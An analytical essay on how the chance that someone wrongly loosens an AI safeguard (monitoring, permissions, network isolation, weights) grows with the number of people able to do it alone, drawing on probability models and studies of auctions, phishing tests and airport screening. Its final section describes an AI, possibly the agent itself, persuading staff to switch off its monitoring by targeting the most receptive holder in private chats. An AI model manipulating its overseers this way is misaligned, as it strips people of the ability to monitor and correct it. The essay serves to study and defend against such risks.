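# The unilateralist's curse when many people can each loosen an AI safeguard

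## What the unilateralist's curse is and when it applies to AI safeguards

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to act too often when any member can act alone on their own judgement, even if all of them mean well. Suppose that forty employees of a company can each switch off the monitoring of an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out long tasks, such as writing and running code or moving files, with little human direction. The monitoring slows the agent down, and an urgent repair is waiting. Thirty-nine employees think that switching it off would be unwise, but the fortieth thinks the repair matters more and switches it off. The others' judgement doesn't affect the outcome because the company lets any one employee decide.

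Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Each member of a group can undertake some initiative regardless of what the others think of it. The initiative has a true value, meaning how much good or harm it would do for everyone, and that value does not depend on who acts. Each member makes their own estimate of the value, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is negative, the initiative should not happen, but it will if even one member overestimates the value by enough. The more members there are, the more likely this becomes (the next section gives the formula).

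The problem comes mostly from people who overestimate the benefit of switching off the monitoring. If switching it off really is a good idea, it hardly matters that some of the forty are too cautious, since somebody will do it anyway. The problem arises even when nobody is selfish or biased. In the model, everybody acts for the common good, and their errors fall evenly on both sides of the truth. Bostrom and colleagues contrast this with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result which they interpret as showing that the average judgement of a large group tends to be accurate. Here the outcome depends on the highest estimate of the benefit, which tends to be further above the truth in a larger group.

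*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, distinguishes the curse from selfishness and optimism. If people typically overrate an initiative, even one person acting alone will often get it wrong, so the size of the group isn't the cause. For example, if a company's engineers all underrate the risks of an unmonitored agent, taking the ability to turn off monitoring away from all but one of them would not fix the problem.

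The fortieth employee may still be right, for example if he knows something the others don't. The claim is about what happens over many such decisions when he has no better information than they do and just thinks more highly of the idea.

### Two historical cases

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Victoria, Australia, asked his family in England to send him rabbits to hunt. Bostrom and colleagues quote his reported opinion that "a few rabbits could do little harm". They point out that many other people could have brought in wild rabbits, and that only one person had to do it. Austin's rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

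Genetic evidence supports the claim that one man's rabbits started the invasion. Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, compared the genes of 187 rabbits from Australia, New Zealand and Europe. Of the 62 from mainland Australia, 57 belonged to one genetic group, which the researchers traced to the 24 animals that reached Melbourne for Austin on Christmas Day 1859. Their descendants spread at about 100 kilometres a year and still cost Australian agriculture an estimated $200 million annually.

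The Australian rabbits show very well how one person can impose an irreversible loss on everybody, but the same research makes them weaker evidence that the most optimistic of many judges prevails. Settlers had kept domestic rabbits in Australia since 1788, and *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle*, a University of Cambridge news article about the study, reports at least 90 further importations before Austin's, none of which led to an invasion. Alves and colleagues think that Austin's animals succeeded because some of them had wild ancestry. A settler in 1859 therefore had seventy years of harmless rabbits to reason from, and neighbours who predicted the harm are hard to find. Austin's misjudgement was quite possibly a shared error, one that many people make for the same reason. He also wanted rabbits to shoot, so he may not have been acting out of concern for the common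 good. The case is also a warning for someone in charge of an AI agent, since a dozen uneventful nights without monitoring are reassuring in much the way that those 90 importations were.

The hydrogen bomb fits the definition better. Bostrom and colleagues write that until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. The Progressive, a small left-wing American magazine, then worked it out. Its staff believed that secrecy left nuclear policy in the hands of a security elite, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to build the weapon. This was a judgement about the common good, and the governments had judged differently with the same information.

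The editors also knew that others opposed publication, because a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who saw a draft and officials of the Department of Energy had urged them not to publish. In March 1979 a federal judge blocked the article. Six months later a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter in which an amateur reconstructed the design. The government then dropped its case, and the Progressive published the article in November. Blocking one publisher achieved little because another could still publish. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publication did more harm than good, so the case illustrates the structure of the curse but doesn't prove that the result was bad.

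### The winner's curse, and what differs

The name comes from auction theory. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces the idea to three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who in 1971 tried to explain why drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico had paid so poorly. Suppose a tract of seabed is worth the same to every company, and each company's experts estimate its worth. The estimates may be right on average, but they vary widely. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner has usually overestimated the tract's worth and loses money or earns less than it expected.

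Thaler gives figures from a 1969 sale of leases in Alaska. The winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million, and on 77 per cent of the tracts the winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up. As he says, this doesn't prove that anybody behaved irrationally, though it is what one would expect if the curse were at work.

Experiments give cleaner evidence because the experimenter knows the true value. In *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983), 419 business students bid for lots of coins and paper clips, with each lot worth exactly $8. Their average estimate was far too low, at $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Similarly, a generally cautious staff doesn't guarantee that a safeguard will stay in place when it should, because the person who loosens it can be too optimistic even when the average view is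 too pessimistic.

Bazerman and Samuelson told the students how many bidders were in each auction (from 4 to 26), but the number had no detectable effect on their bids, even though winning against 25 rivals is a much stronger sign of having overestimated than winning against three. Experience may not help much either. Thaler describes a similar experiment in which managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts as part of their work, did no better than students.

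The winner's curse and the unilateralist's curse have the same arithmetic but involve different motives. A bidder wants to buy only if the purchase is good for himself, while a person in a unilateralist situation wants to act only if acting is good for everyone. Despite the less selfish motive, the unilateralist's curse is worse in one respect. The bidder who overpays loses his own money, so he has some chance of learning from the mistake. The employee who wrongly switches off the monitoring harms his thirty-nine colleagues, the company's customers and perhaps the public, and he may never find out that he did.

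### AI safeguards and who can loosen them

From here on, a safeguard is a rule, setting or technical limit that restricts what an AI system can do or preserves people's ability to monitor, correct or stop it. Loosening a safeguard means making any change that gives the system more freedom or makes it harder for its overseers to monitor or control. A holder is a person who can loosen a given safeguard without anyone else's agreement.

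| Safeguard | What it does | A typical loosening | Staff who can often make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Lets people or software check the agent's actions and raise an alarm | Switching the monitor off, or making it report less | Engineers who run the agent, on-call staff, security staff |
| Permissions | Limit the files, accounts and tools that the agent can use | Giving the agent an administrator's account | Infrastructure engineers, owners of each tool, sometimes ordinary users |
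| Network isolation | Keeps the agent away from the internet or from other internal systems | Opening a connection to an outside address | Network engineers, cloud administrators |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before any user's request | Deleting an instruction to ask before irreversible steps | Product engineers, anyone who can edit the live configuration |
| Access to model weights | Restricts who can copy or run the numbers that make up the trained model | Copying the weights to a less protected machine | Researchers, storage administrators, security staff |

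The last column describes common practice in running software, and companies differ. Some already require a second person for several of these changes, so those changes have no holders. Job titles don't reliably show who is a holder. An engineer with no connection to monitoring is a holder if he can edit the monitor's settings file, and so is someone who changed teams last year and still has access. Emergency accounts add more holders. If a company counts forty holders by asking who is supposed to have the switch, it should expect to find others when it checks who can actually use it.

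The safeguards also differ in how much damage a single mistake can do. An engineer can restore a system prompt in minutes, though a bad one may have reached many users by then (xAI blamed an unauthorised prompt change for its chatbot Grok's behaviour in May 2025). But once a copy of the model's weights has left the company, nobody can call it back, and whoever has it can run the model without the company's monitoring, permissions or prompt.

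### A test for recognising the situation

The definition and the discussion around it yield four questions to ask about any particular loosening:

1. Can several people each do it alone, whatever the others think?
2. Do the effects fall on everyone, including those who would have refused?
3. Might sensible holders, judging separately, disagree about whether it is a good idea?
4. Would it be costly to undo?

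The fourth condition is a matter of degree. Bostrom and colleagues say that the curse persists in a milder form when people can reverse the action, because reversal wastes effort, damage may occur before anyone notices, and those who disagree may keep undoing each other's work. The third condition also has a limit. Bostrom and colleagues show in a footnote to their 2013 version that adding holders does no harm if a change is so plainly disastrous that no holder could think it good. This assumes that every holder means well, so it doesn't cover saboteurs. The curse can apply even if the holders don't know one another or how many of them there are.

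The case of the forty employees passes the test. Each can switch off the monitoring alone, the agent works on systems that all of them and the company's customers rely on, and they disagree, thirty-nine to one. On the fourth question, a loosening is as hard to undo as whatever the system did in the meantime. Anybody can switch the monitoring back on in a second, but that won't restore any records the agent deleted or retrieve any data it sent outside the company while it was unmonitored, and the company may have no log of what happened.

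*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) describes a case that fails the test. A researcher using a computer to screen molecules finds a promising malaria drug, but the screening also warns of possible side effects. Many competing researchers are doing similar work. Armstrong says the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on to the next stage of development, because a long series of later stages exists to find side effects and dangers. The researcher can act alone and others might judge differently, so the answer to the first and third questions is yes. But sending the molecule for further tests doesn't yet expose any patients to it, and the next stage can drop it.

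If an independent reviewer must approve an engineer's draft of wider permissions for an agent before it takes effect, the reviewer can catch the engineer's mistakes. But if the reviewer approves every draft, the engineer is the last person to think about the change, even if the procedure is called a review.

### Where institutions already manage the curse

Armstrong thinks that the drug researcher's position is common. He accepts the theory of the curse but doubts that it applies everywhere. Most cities, he supposes, could afford to spray sulphates into the upper air to cool the planet, but it seems very unlikely that one city would start a project with global effects if the rest of the world objected. Countries have learned to settle such matters through slow negotiations, in which they share their information and their estimates of the benefits. Nobody designed those institutions to counter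 the curse, but they do so as a by-product. In markets, the error is even useful. Most founders who back an idea that everyone else thinks is worthless are wrong, but society benefits from letting them try.

He then names the areas where this comfort is missing. The first is rare disasters, because institutions learn from experience and have little experience of them. His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The scientists had safety reviews, but these were designed for ordinary research problems, and there was no reason to suppose they could handle a small chance of catastrophe. Scarce data also makes people rely more on their own models, so their estimates vary more, which makes the curse worse. Another area is weak regulation. In the 1920s no government was equipped to catch the harm from lead in petrol, so the designer needed to be far more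 careful than someone whom a competent regulator would have stopped. New technology often has no rules at all, and a large firm can release it to a great many people before any rules are made.

Armstrong places artificial intelligence in all of these areas at once, though in 2016 he specified future AI, not current AI. He argues from examples rather than measurements, so a company can't use his argument to judge how well its own procedures work. The argument does suggest where those procedures might fail. Most software firms' procedures for changes developed around faults that engineers notice quickly and can reverse by restoring an earlier version. These procedures will probably catch a setting that crashes the website, but they have no visible fault to detect when an agent runs unwatched overnight and leaves everything apparently in order.

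## Estimating how likely a mistaken loosening is

A company that lets any of forty people switch off an agent's monitoring needs to know how likely it is that at least one of them will do so when it is a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues derive a formula for this probability from their model of the curse. The only inputs are the number of people and each person's chance of misjudging, but that chance is hard to measure.

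### The model step by step

A proposed loosening has a true value, V*. Each of the N holders estimates this value with an error d, which is positive if the holder is too optimistic about the change and negative if too pessimistic. A holder loosens the safeguard if his estimate, V* + d, is above zero.

If the change is harmful, V* is below zero, and a holder acts only if his error is larger than −V*. For example, if V* is −2, he has to err upwards by more than 2. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the errors, so that F(x) is the probability that an error is x or less. The probability of an error above x is then 1 − F(x). Putting in −V* for x gives the individual error rate p, the probability that one person judges a harmful change to be beneficial:

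p = 1 − F(−V*)

One holder gets it right with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, so that one holder's error gives no information about another's, all N get it right with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance P that at least one person acts is the remainder:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

V* is measured in standard deviations of one person's error, which show how widely people's judgements of the same change vary. A V* of −2 therefore means damage twice that standard deviation, whatever its absolute size. Even a catastrophe can have a V* of only −1 if the evidence about it is so poor that sensible people's estimates vary very widely.

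Bostrom and colleagues consider the case where V* = −1 and errors follow a normal distribution. One person then has a 15.9 per cent chance of acting wrongly. They write that the risk of a wrong action passes 50 per cent with four people, but it is 49.9 per cent with four and 57.8 per cent with five, so five people are needed.

### The forty holders

Suppose, for illustration, that switching off the monitoring has a V* of −2. Each holder's chance of getting it wrong, p, is then 2.3 per cent. Most managers would be happy to trust people with that error rate, but with forty holders, the chance that somebody switches the monitoring off is 60 per cent.

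The table gives the chance that at least one person loosens the safeguard, for different numbers of people able to loosen it and for harmful changes of different sizes. The calculations are based on the assumption that people's errors are independent and normally distributed.

| Holders (N) | V* = −1 | V* = −1.5 | V* = −2 | V* = −2.5 | V* = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
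| 5 | 57.8% | 29.2% | 10.9% | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 49.9% | 20.6% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 40 | 99.9% | 93.7% | 60.2% | 22.1% | 5.3% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 90.0% | 46.4% | 12.6% |

Halving the number of holders helps less than one might hope. With twenty instead of forty, the risk at V* = −2 is still 37 per cent, and to get it below 5 per cent the company could keep only two. Better information can do much more. If clearer evidence about the agent halved the scatter of people's judgements, the same damage would have a V* of −4 instead of −2, and the risk with all forty holders would be about 0.1 per cent. (That figure leans heavily on the normal curve and on independence, both of which are doubtful.)

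N should count only the holders who consider the change. If only ten of the forty are on duty that night and know about the repair, the row for ten applies, and the risk is 21 per cent.

In a note to their 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues multiply the chance of action by V* to get the expected value of leaving the decision to such a group. For forty holders, the expected loss is greatest when V* is about −1.6, where it reaches about 1.4 units, compared with at most 0.17 for a single holder. Much worse changes do more damage but hardly anyone approves them, and milder ones nearly always go ahead but do little damage. The most worrying changes are therefore the moderately bad ones that a sensible person might just about defend.

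The 60 per cent figure also applies only to harmful changes. If ninety of a hundred proposals have a V* of +2 and ten have a V* of −2, forty holders will almost certainly carry out all ninety good ones and about six of the bad ones. A manager who reviews the log will find that 94 per cent of the loosenings were good, and may conclude that the staff have excellent judgement even though they let through most of the harmful proposals.

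### Why a crowd can be wise and still get this wrong

The French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It suggests that larger groups make better decisions. The theorem assumes that a group votes on a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and that the voters err independently. *Jury theorems*, a survey of such results, distinguishes two conclusions of these theorems. The first is that a majority of a larger group is more likely to be right than a majority of a smaller group or a single person. The second is that the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

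The theorem and the unilateralist's curse are both correct because they concern different features of the same judgements. When the five people face a change with V* = −1, each has a 15.9 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance that a majority is wrong is only 3.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one is wrong is 57.8 per cent. Adding people therefore makes a mistaken loosening less likely if the company follows the majority, but more likely if one person's approval is enough.

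When forty holders judge a change with V* = −2, the average of their estimates will typically be within about 0.16 of the truth, because their independent errors mostly cancel. The highest estimate will, on average, be about 2.16 above the truth, which puts it just over zero. With a hundred holders, the average will typically be within 0.1 of the truth, while the highest estimate will be about 2.5 above it.

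Bostrom and colleagues note that Condorcet's theorem only requires voters' competence to be above 50 per cent on average, and that some correlation between votes does no harm to majority voting. But Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) argue that the independence assumption is "notoriously violated" in practice and leads to the misleading conclusion that huge crowds are infallible. They prove a more modest theorem, that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. The formula for the curse also assumes independence, so it overstates the chance of a mistaken loosening when people's errors are positively correlated.

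### What happens when the assumptions fail

Colleagues who read the same incident reports and sat through the same training won't make independent errors. If their errors are positively correlated and p stays the same, the chance that at least one of them errs is lower than the formula gives. This is a theorem for normally distributed errors. Forty people who think alike are closer to being one person, so there are fewer separate chances for a mistake. Majority votes are different, because shared errors make them less reliable.

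The size of the effect depends on how strongly the holders' errors are correlated. If half of the variation in each holder's error comes from something that affects everyone equally, the correlation between any two holders' errors is 0.5, and the risk at V* = −2 falls from 60 to 27 per cent. If all forty always made the same error, the risk would be 2.3 per cent.

Correlated errors make it less likely that anyone approves the change, but they don't alter the expected number of holders who would approve it, which is still forty times 2.3 per cent, or about 0.9. When anybody does approve, the average number who do is 1.5 if errors are independent and 3.4 if their correlation is 0.5. An engineer who wants a second opinion is therefore more likely to find a colleague who shares his mistake when errors are correlated, which weakens any rule that requires several people to agree. Whatever makes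 the errors similar may also raise p, as a persuasive AI that talks with all forty holders could do.

The formula also gives every holder the same p, but real holders differ. For a given average, these differences raise the group's risk, and the average can conceal one person who accounts for most of it. If thirty-nine holders each had a p of 1 per cent and the fortieth had a p of 53 per cent, the average would still be 2.3 per cent, but the group's risk would be 68 per cent instead of 60.

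The next assumption is that errors fall evenly on both sides of the truth. If the staff as a whole are too optimistic by half a standard deviation, a change with V* = −2 looks to them like one with V* = −1.5, and the table gives a risk of 94 per cent for forty holders. If they are too pessimistic by the same amount, the risk is 22 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues point out that general pessimism may offset the curse for a while. But the risk rises towards certainty as the number of holders grows, as long as errors large enough to cause someone to act remain possible.

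The shape of the bell curve also matters, mostly for very bad changes. Under the normal curve, errors of more than three standard deviations are extremely rare, but people may well make them more often, for example by misreading what a setting does. One standard alternative is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has more extreme values. Scaled to the same standard deviation, it gives nearly the same p as the normal curve at V* = −2. At V* = −3, p is five times as high, and the risk for forty holders is 24 per cent instead of 5. The low risks in the right-hand column of the table are therefore not very reassuring.

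The model also assumes that everyone aims at the same common good. Bostrom and colleagues observe that when people act out of self-interest, the decision can go wrong because a person's interest differs from everyone's or because he misjudges his own interest. An engineer whose repair is late gains from an unmonitored agent, which raises his p as optimism does, except that better evidence about the agent won't correct it. Fear of blame lowers p. Holders may also agree about the consequences but weigh them differently, with one caring more about customers' privacy and another about keeping the service running. These differences make their judgements vary more, which moves V* closer to zero and raises the risk.

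Finally, the formula covers only one occasion. If three separate harmful changes of the same size come up in a year, each with a 60 per cent risk, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 94 per cent. The effect of repeating the same proposal is less clear. If each holder's opinion is fixed, asking again adds no risk. But if people judge afresh each time, and are sometimes tired or in a hurry, each reconsideration works like an additional holder, so one person who reconsiders a bad idea forty times would be about as dangerous as forty people who consider it once.

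All of this assumes that holders take their own estimates at face value. A holder who knows about the curse could demand stronger evidence before acting. The section on what a person who can act alone should do covers whether people can really do this.

### Measuring the individual error rate

Nobody can look up V* or the distribution of the errors for a real change, but the second formula needs only p, which a company can try to measure directly. It can mix proposals it knows to be bad in with the real ones and estimate p from how often a holder approves them. A small team would write the test proposals, check with outside experts that each one is harmful, and send them through the same ticket queue or chat channel as ordinary requests. The team would also have to make sure that an approved test proposal never takes effect.

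If p is low, most records will be clean, so a clean record is weak evidence of how low p is. Suppose that holders have judged sixty harmful test proposals and refused them all. If p were 5 per cent, the chance of this would be 0.95^60, or 4.6 per cent. Statisticians usually treat a value as implausible at about that level, so p could still be nearly 5 per cent. With forty holders, a p of 5 per cent means an 87 per cent chance that at least one of them approves the next harmful change.

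Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a shortcut for this calculation to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After n patients without one, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n, provided n is above 30, so the limit is 5 per cent when n is 60. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, describe the rule as very accurate for large n and note that it applies to independent trials.

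The 87 per cent is an upper limit, not a best guess. After sixty clean trials, someone who had started by treating every value of p from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely would estimate about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of forty holders approves the next harmful change. Starting from a belief that the staff are careful would give a lower figure, but much of the reassurance would then come from that belief rather than from the trials. A company with a real problem could also get a clean record. In the running example, where p is 2.3 per cent and the group's risk is 60 per cent, the company would still pass all sixty trials one time in four.

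To show with the same confidence that the risk for forty holders is below 5 per cent, the company must show that p is below about 0.13 per cent. This requires about 2,300 clean trials, or roughly 58 per holder, which would take almost five years if each holder judged one test proposal a month. A company with four holders would need only about 230 trials, but at the same rate per person they would also take almost five years.

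Test proposals can reveal a serious problem within months, even though they take years to rule one out. Three wrong approvals in sixty trials would make it implausible that p is below 1 per cent, and at 1 per cent the chance that at least one of forty holders wrongly approves a proposal is already about a third.

If the company is going to collect 2,300 judgements anyway, it would do better to send the same fifty-nine test proposals to all forty holders separately than to send a different proposal each time. It can then count the proposals that at least one holder approved, which measures the group's risk directly, without assuming that the holders err independently or have the same p. If no holder approved any of the fifty-nine, that would put the group's risk below 5 per cent. However, the design only works if the holders don't discuss the proposals with one another and the fifty-nine are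 a fair sample of the bad ideas that might come up. Neither design measures how often holders think of bad ideas themselves and act on them.

### What simulated phishing shows about test items

Many organisations already run tests of this kind for phishing, which is fraudulent email that tries to get people to click on a harmful link. They send staff a harmless imitation and record who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses one of the largest programmes, which covered 19,789 employees at the medical centre of the University of California San Diego for eight months in 2023. Each employee received one email a month, and the programme used ten different emails in all. The centre randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group. Anyone who clicked saw a training page, except in the control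 group, where the link led to an ordinary error message.

The share of people who clicked depended heavily on the email. A message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8 per cent of recipients, and one about a change in vacation policy fooled 30.8 per cent. Even the click rates for two emails about employee benefits differed by a factor of four. Training had a much smaller effect, as trained employees clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group.

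The value of p therefore depends on the proposal as much as on the people who judge it. If a company tests its forty holders with clumsy proposals, it will measure a low p and learn little about how they'd respond to a well-argued one. To tell whether its staff have improved from one year to the next, it needs either equally tempting proposals in both years or a control group, which Ho and colleagues used. Even a weak lure can fool someone in a large group. At 1.8 per cent per person, a randomly chosen group of forty would have a 52 per cent chance of containing somebody who clicked on the password message.

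The programme is also relevant to the assumption of a single occasion. In the first month 9.7 per cent of employees clicked on a link, and by the end of the eighth month 56 per cent had done so at least once. If every email had been an independent trial at the average click rate of about 12.7 per cent, about 64 per cent would have clicked at least once. So the clicks were only slightly concentrated among the same people. Ho and colleagues conclude that people who avoid early phishing emails will not necessarily avoid later ones. A company therefore can't use a handful of tests to identify a few careless holders and assume that the rest are safe.

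The click rates don't carry over to AI safeguards. A nurse who clicks on a link between seeing two patients isn't weighing the consequences for everyone, and the writer of the email is trying to deceive her. An engineer who decides whether to switch off monitoring presumably thinks for longer, though perhaps not much longer during an urgent repair. The researchers also had to remove some clicks from their data because, in two of the early months, Microsoft's security software opened some of the links by itself. A company whose staff use AI assistants to read and answer requests would likewise need to know which approvals came from a person.

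### What airport screening shows about accuracy

Airports have a more developed version of the same idea. Screeners look at X-rays of passengers' bags all day and hardly ever see a real weapon, so software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into a small share of the X-rays. It records whether the screener notices and shows them the result immediately. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who score below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before they return to work.

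Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined four years of records from one European airport, covering 728 screeners and 1,199,838 test images, which software inserted into 2.9 per cent of bags. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the test images also did better in the covert tests. But the screeners found 79 per cent of the real items, a lower rate than for the test images.

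The test images thus ranked screeners well but overstated everyone's performance. One likely reason is that screeners can recognise some of them as tests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 such images. The screeners judged 34 per cent to contain visible flaws or an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The proportion was 65 per cent when the software had projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray and 8 per cent when it had used a bag. Test proposals for loosening a safeguard could easily be recognisable too, for instance if they all come from an employee nobody has heard of, and the measured p would then be too low.

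Scoring individuals takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues calculated that each screener had to see 93 test images in the first half-year, and 189 in the last, before 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected differences in skill rather than chance. Reaching 90 per cent would have taken 481 images per screener on average. The numbers rose because average scores rose, leaving less room for differences, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had just seen the same images too often. A company is unlikely to have that many test judgements from each of its forty holders.

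The frequency of the test items is a further problem, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely occur. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and that most attempts to reduce it have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a set of experiments that tried seven remedies. The only one that worked was inserting short periods with many targets and immediate feedback, which also increased false alarms.

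In these experiments people searched for objects in pictures, which is a different task from judging a proposal. But an engineer who has met a test proposal every few days for a month is probably more suspicious than one who meets a harmful proposal once a year. If the company tests intensively for a month and then stops, it will have measured p under unusually favourable conditions. It could instead run occasional tests permanently, which would also keep people somewhat alert. But at the airport's rate of 2.9 per cent, 2,300 test judgements would have to be spread among a total of about 80,000. An airport screens that many bags fairly quickly, but forty holders who together judge ten loosenings a day would need about twenty-two years.

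## How a persuasive AI raises the risk

The calculations so far assume that each holder judges the change without help or pressure. But an engineer who can switch off an agent's monitoring may spend much of the day talking with an AI, perhaps the agent itself, and may well ask it whether the monitoring is worth the delay. If the AI argues for switching the monitoring off, the engineer is more likely to make a mistake. This can happen in several ways, which the table applies to the running example, with V* = −2 and independent errors.

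| What the AI does | What changes in the model | Risk of a mistaken loosening |
|---|---|---|
| Moves all forty holders half a standard deviation towards loosening | Everyone's average error | From 60% to 94% |
| Moves twenty holders half a standard deviation towards loosening and twenty as far away from it | The spread of the errors | From 60% to 78% |
| Raises the question with all forty instead of the ten on duty | The number of holders who consider it | From 21% to 60% |
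| Moves only the holder who already likes the idea most, by half a standard deviation | The highest estimate | From 60% to 94% |
| Asks a single holder thirty times, and he judges afresh each time | The number of judgements | From 2.3% to 50% |

### Moving everyone's estimate

Even a shift of half a standard deviation raises each person's chance of misjudging from 2.3 to 6.7 per cent, in the same way that general optimism among the staff would. Nearly all of the forty would still refuse, and most would say that the AI hadn't convinced them.

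The most direct evidence of how much an AI can change people's views comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems. The paper reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

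| Persuader | Number | Preparation | Average shift compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | Three hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About eight paid hours of research | 8.3 points |
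| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About eight more hours, with a tool that let them study the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | Six models | Instructions to persuade by giving information | About 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues themselves, and the best of them could win £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

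The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37.

These were opinions on public policy, so they translate only roughly into the model. If people's answers were spread evenly over the scale, their standard deviation would be about 29 points, and a shift of 13 points would be nearly half a standard deviation. The same shift in all forty holders would raise the risk of a mistaken loosening from 60 to 92 per cent. The debaters' shift of 8.3 points would raise it to 83 per cent, and the slowed-down AI's shift would raise it to about 86. A company could therefore remove an AI's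 advantage over a champion debater by limiting the length and speed of its messages, but each of the forty holders would still be talking with something about as persuasive as a champion debater.

In the fourth experiment, each person could donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. AI can also steer purchases. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), five models that subtly persuaded shoppers succeeded 29 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance. These stakes are small, and an engineer would presumably think harder before loosening a safeguard.

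When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about an election some months away, but less so about an AI safeguard, because a convinced engineer can loosen it during the conversation.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), however, found insufficient evidence of an overall difference between models and human persuaders. It drew on only 7 studies, with 17,422 participants, and came out before Hackenburg and colleagues had finished their experiments, some of which used models from 2026. An AI doesn't have to be more persuasive than people to raise the risk. On the same rough translation, an AI that argued only as well as the randomly chosen online workers would raise the risk to 74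 per cent if it talked with all forty holders, which few human colleagues have time to do.

### Reaching the person most likely to agree

An argument can also divide the staff. Suppose the AI stresses how long customers have been waiting, which impresses the engineers who run the service but irritates the security team. If half the holders become more favourable and the other half become less favourable by the same amount, a staff survey will show no average effect. The risk still rises to 78 per cent, because those who became less favourable were already unlikely to act, so their extra caution prevents very little.

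An AI can hold forty conversations at once, including with people who are off duty and wouldn't otherwise have thought about the monitoring that night. If the conversations are private, no holder learns what the others said. An engineer who knows that the repair touches payment records could refute the AI's case where everyone would read it if they shared a channel, but in a private chat she protects only her own decision. Private conversations also let the AI give each person a different argument, which makes their errors less alike and so raises the risk for a given p.

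The AI doesn't have to talk with everyone, though. The outcome depends on the highest estimate, so raising only that one increases the risk from 60 to 94 per cent, as much as raising all forty would. Raising the estimate of one holder picked at random increases the risk only to 62 per cent. Almost all of the increase therefore comes from choosing the right person. An AI that reads the staff's tickets and chat messages may have a fair idea of who complains about the monitoring most.

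Most evidence on whether an AI persuades better when it knows its audience comes from tailoring messages to a given person. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which covers 91,000 persuasive conversations, tested models that were given people's initial opinions and the reasons for them, and sometimes also nine facts about them, such as age and party. This information helped only a little compared with using larger models or training them further to persuade. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites a study by Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky in which political advertisements matched to the reader's personality were more persuasive, though the effects on individuals were small. These findings are somewhat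 reassuring for a company, but the studies don't test an AI that picks whichever of forty people is easiest to persuade.

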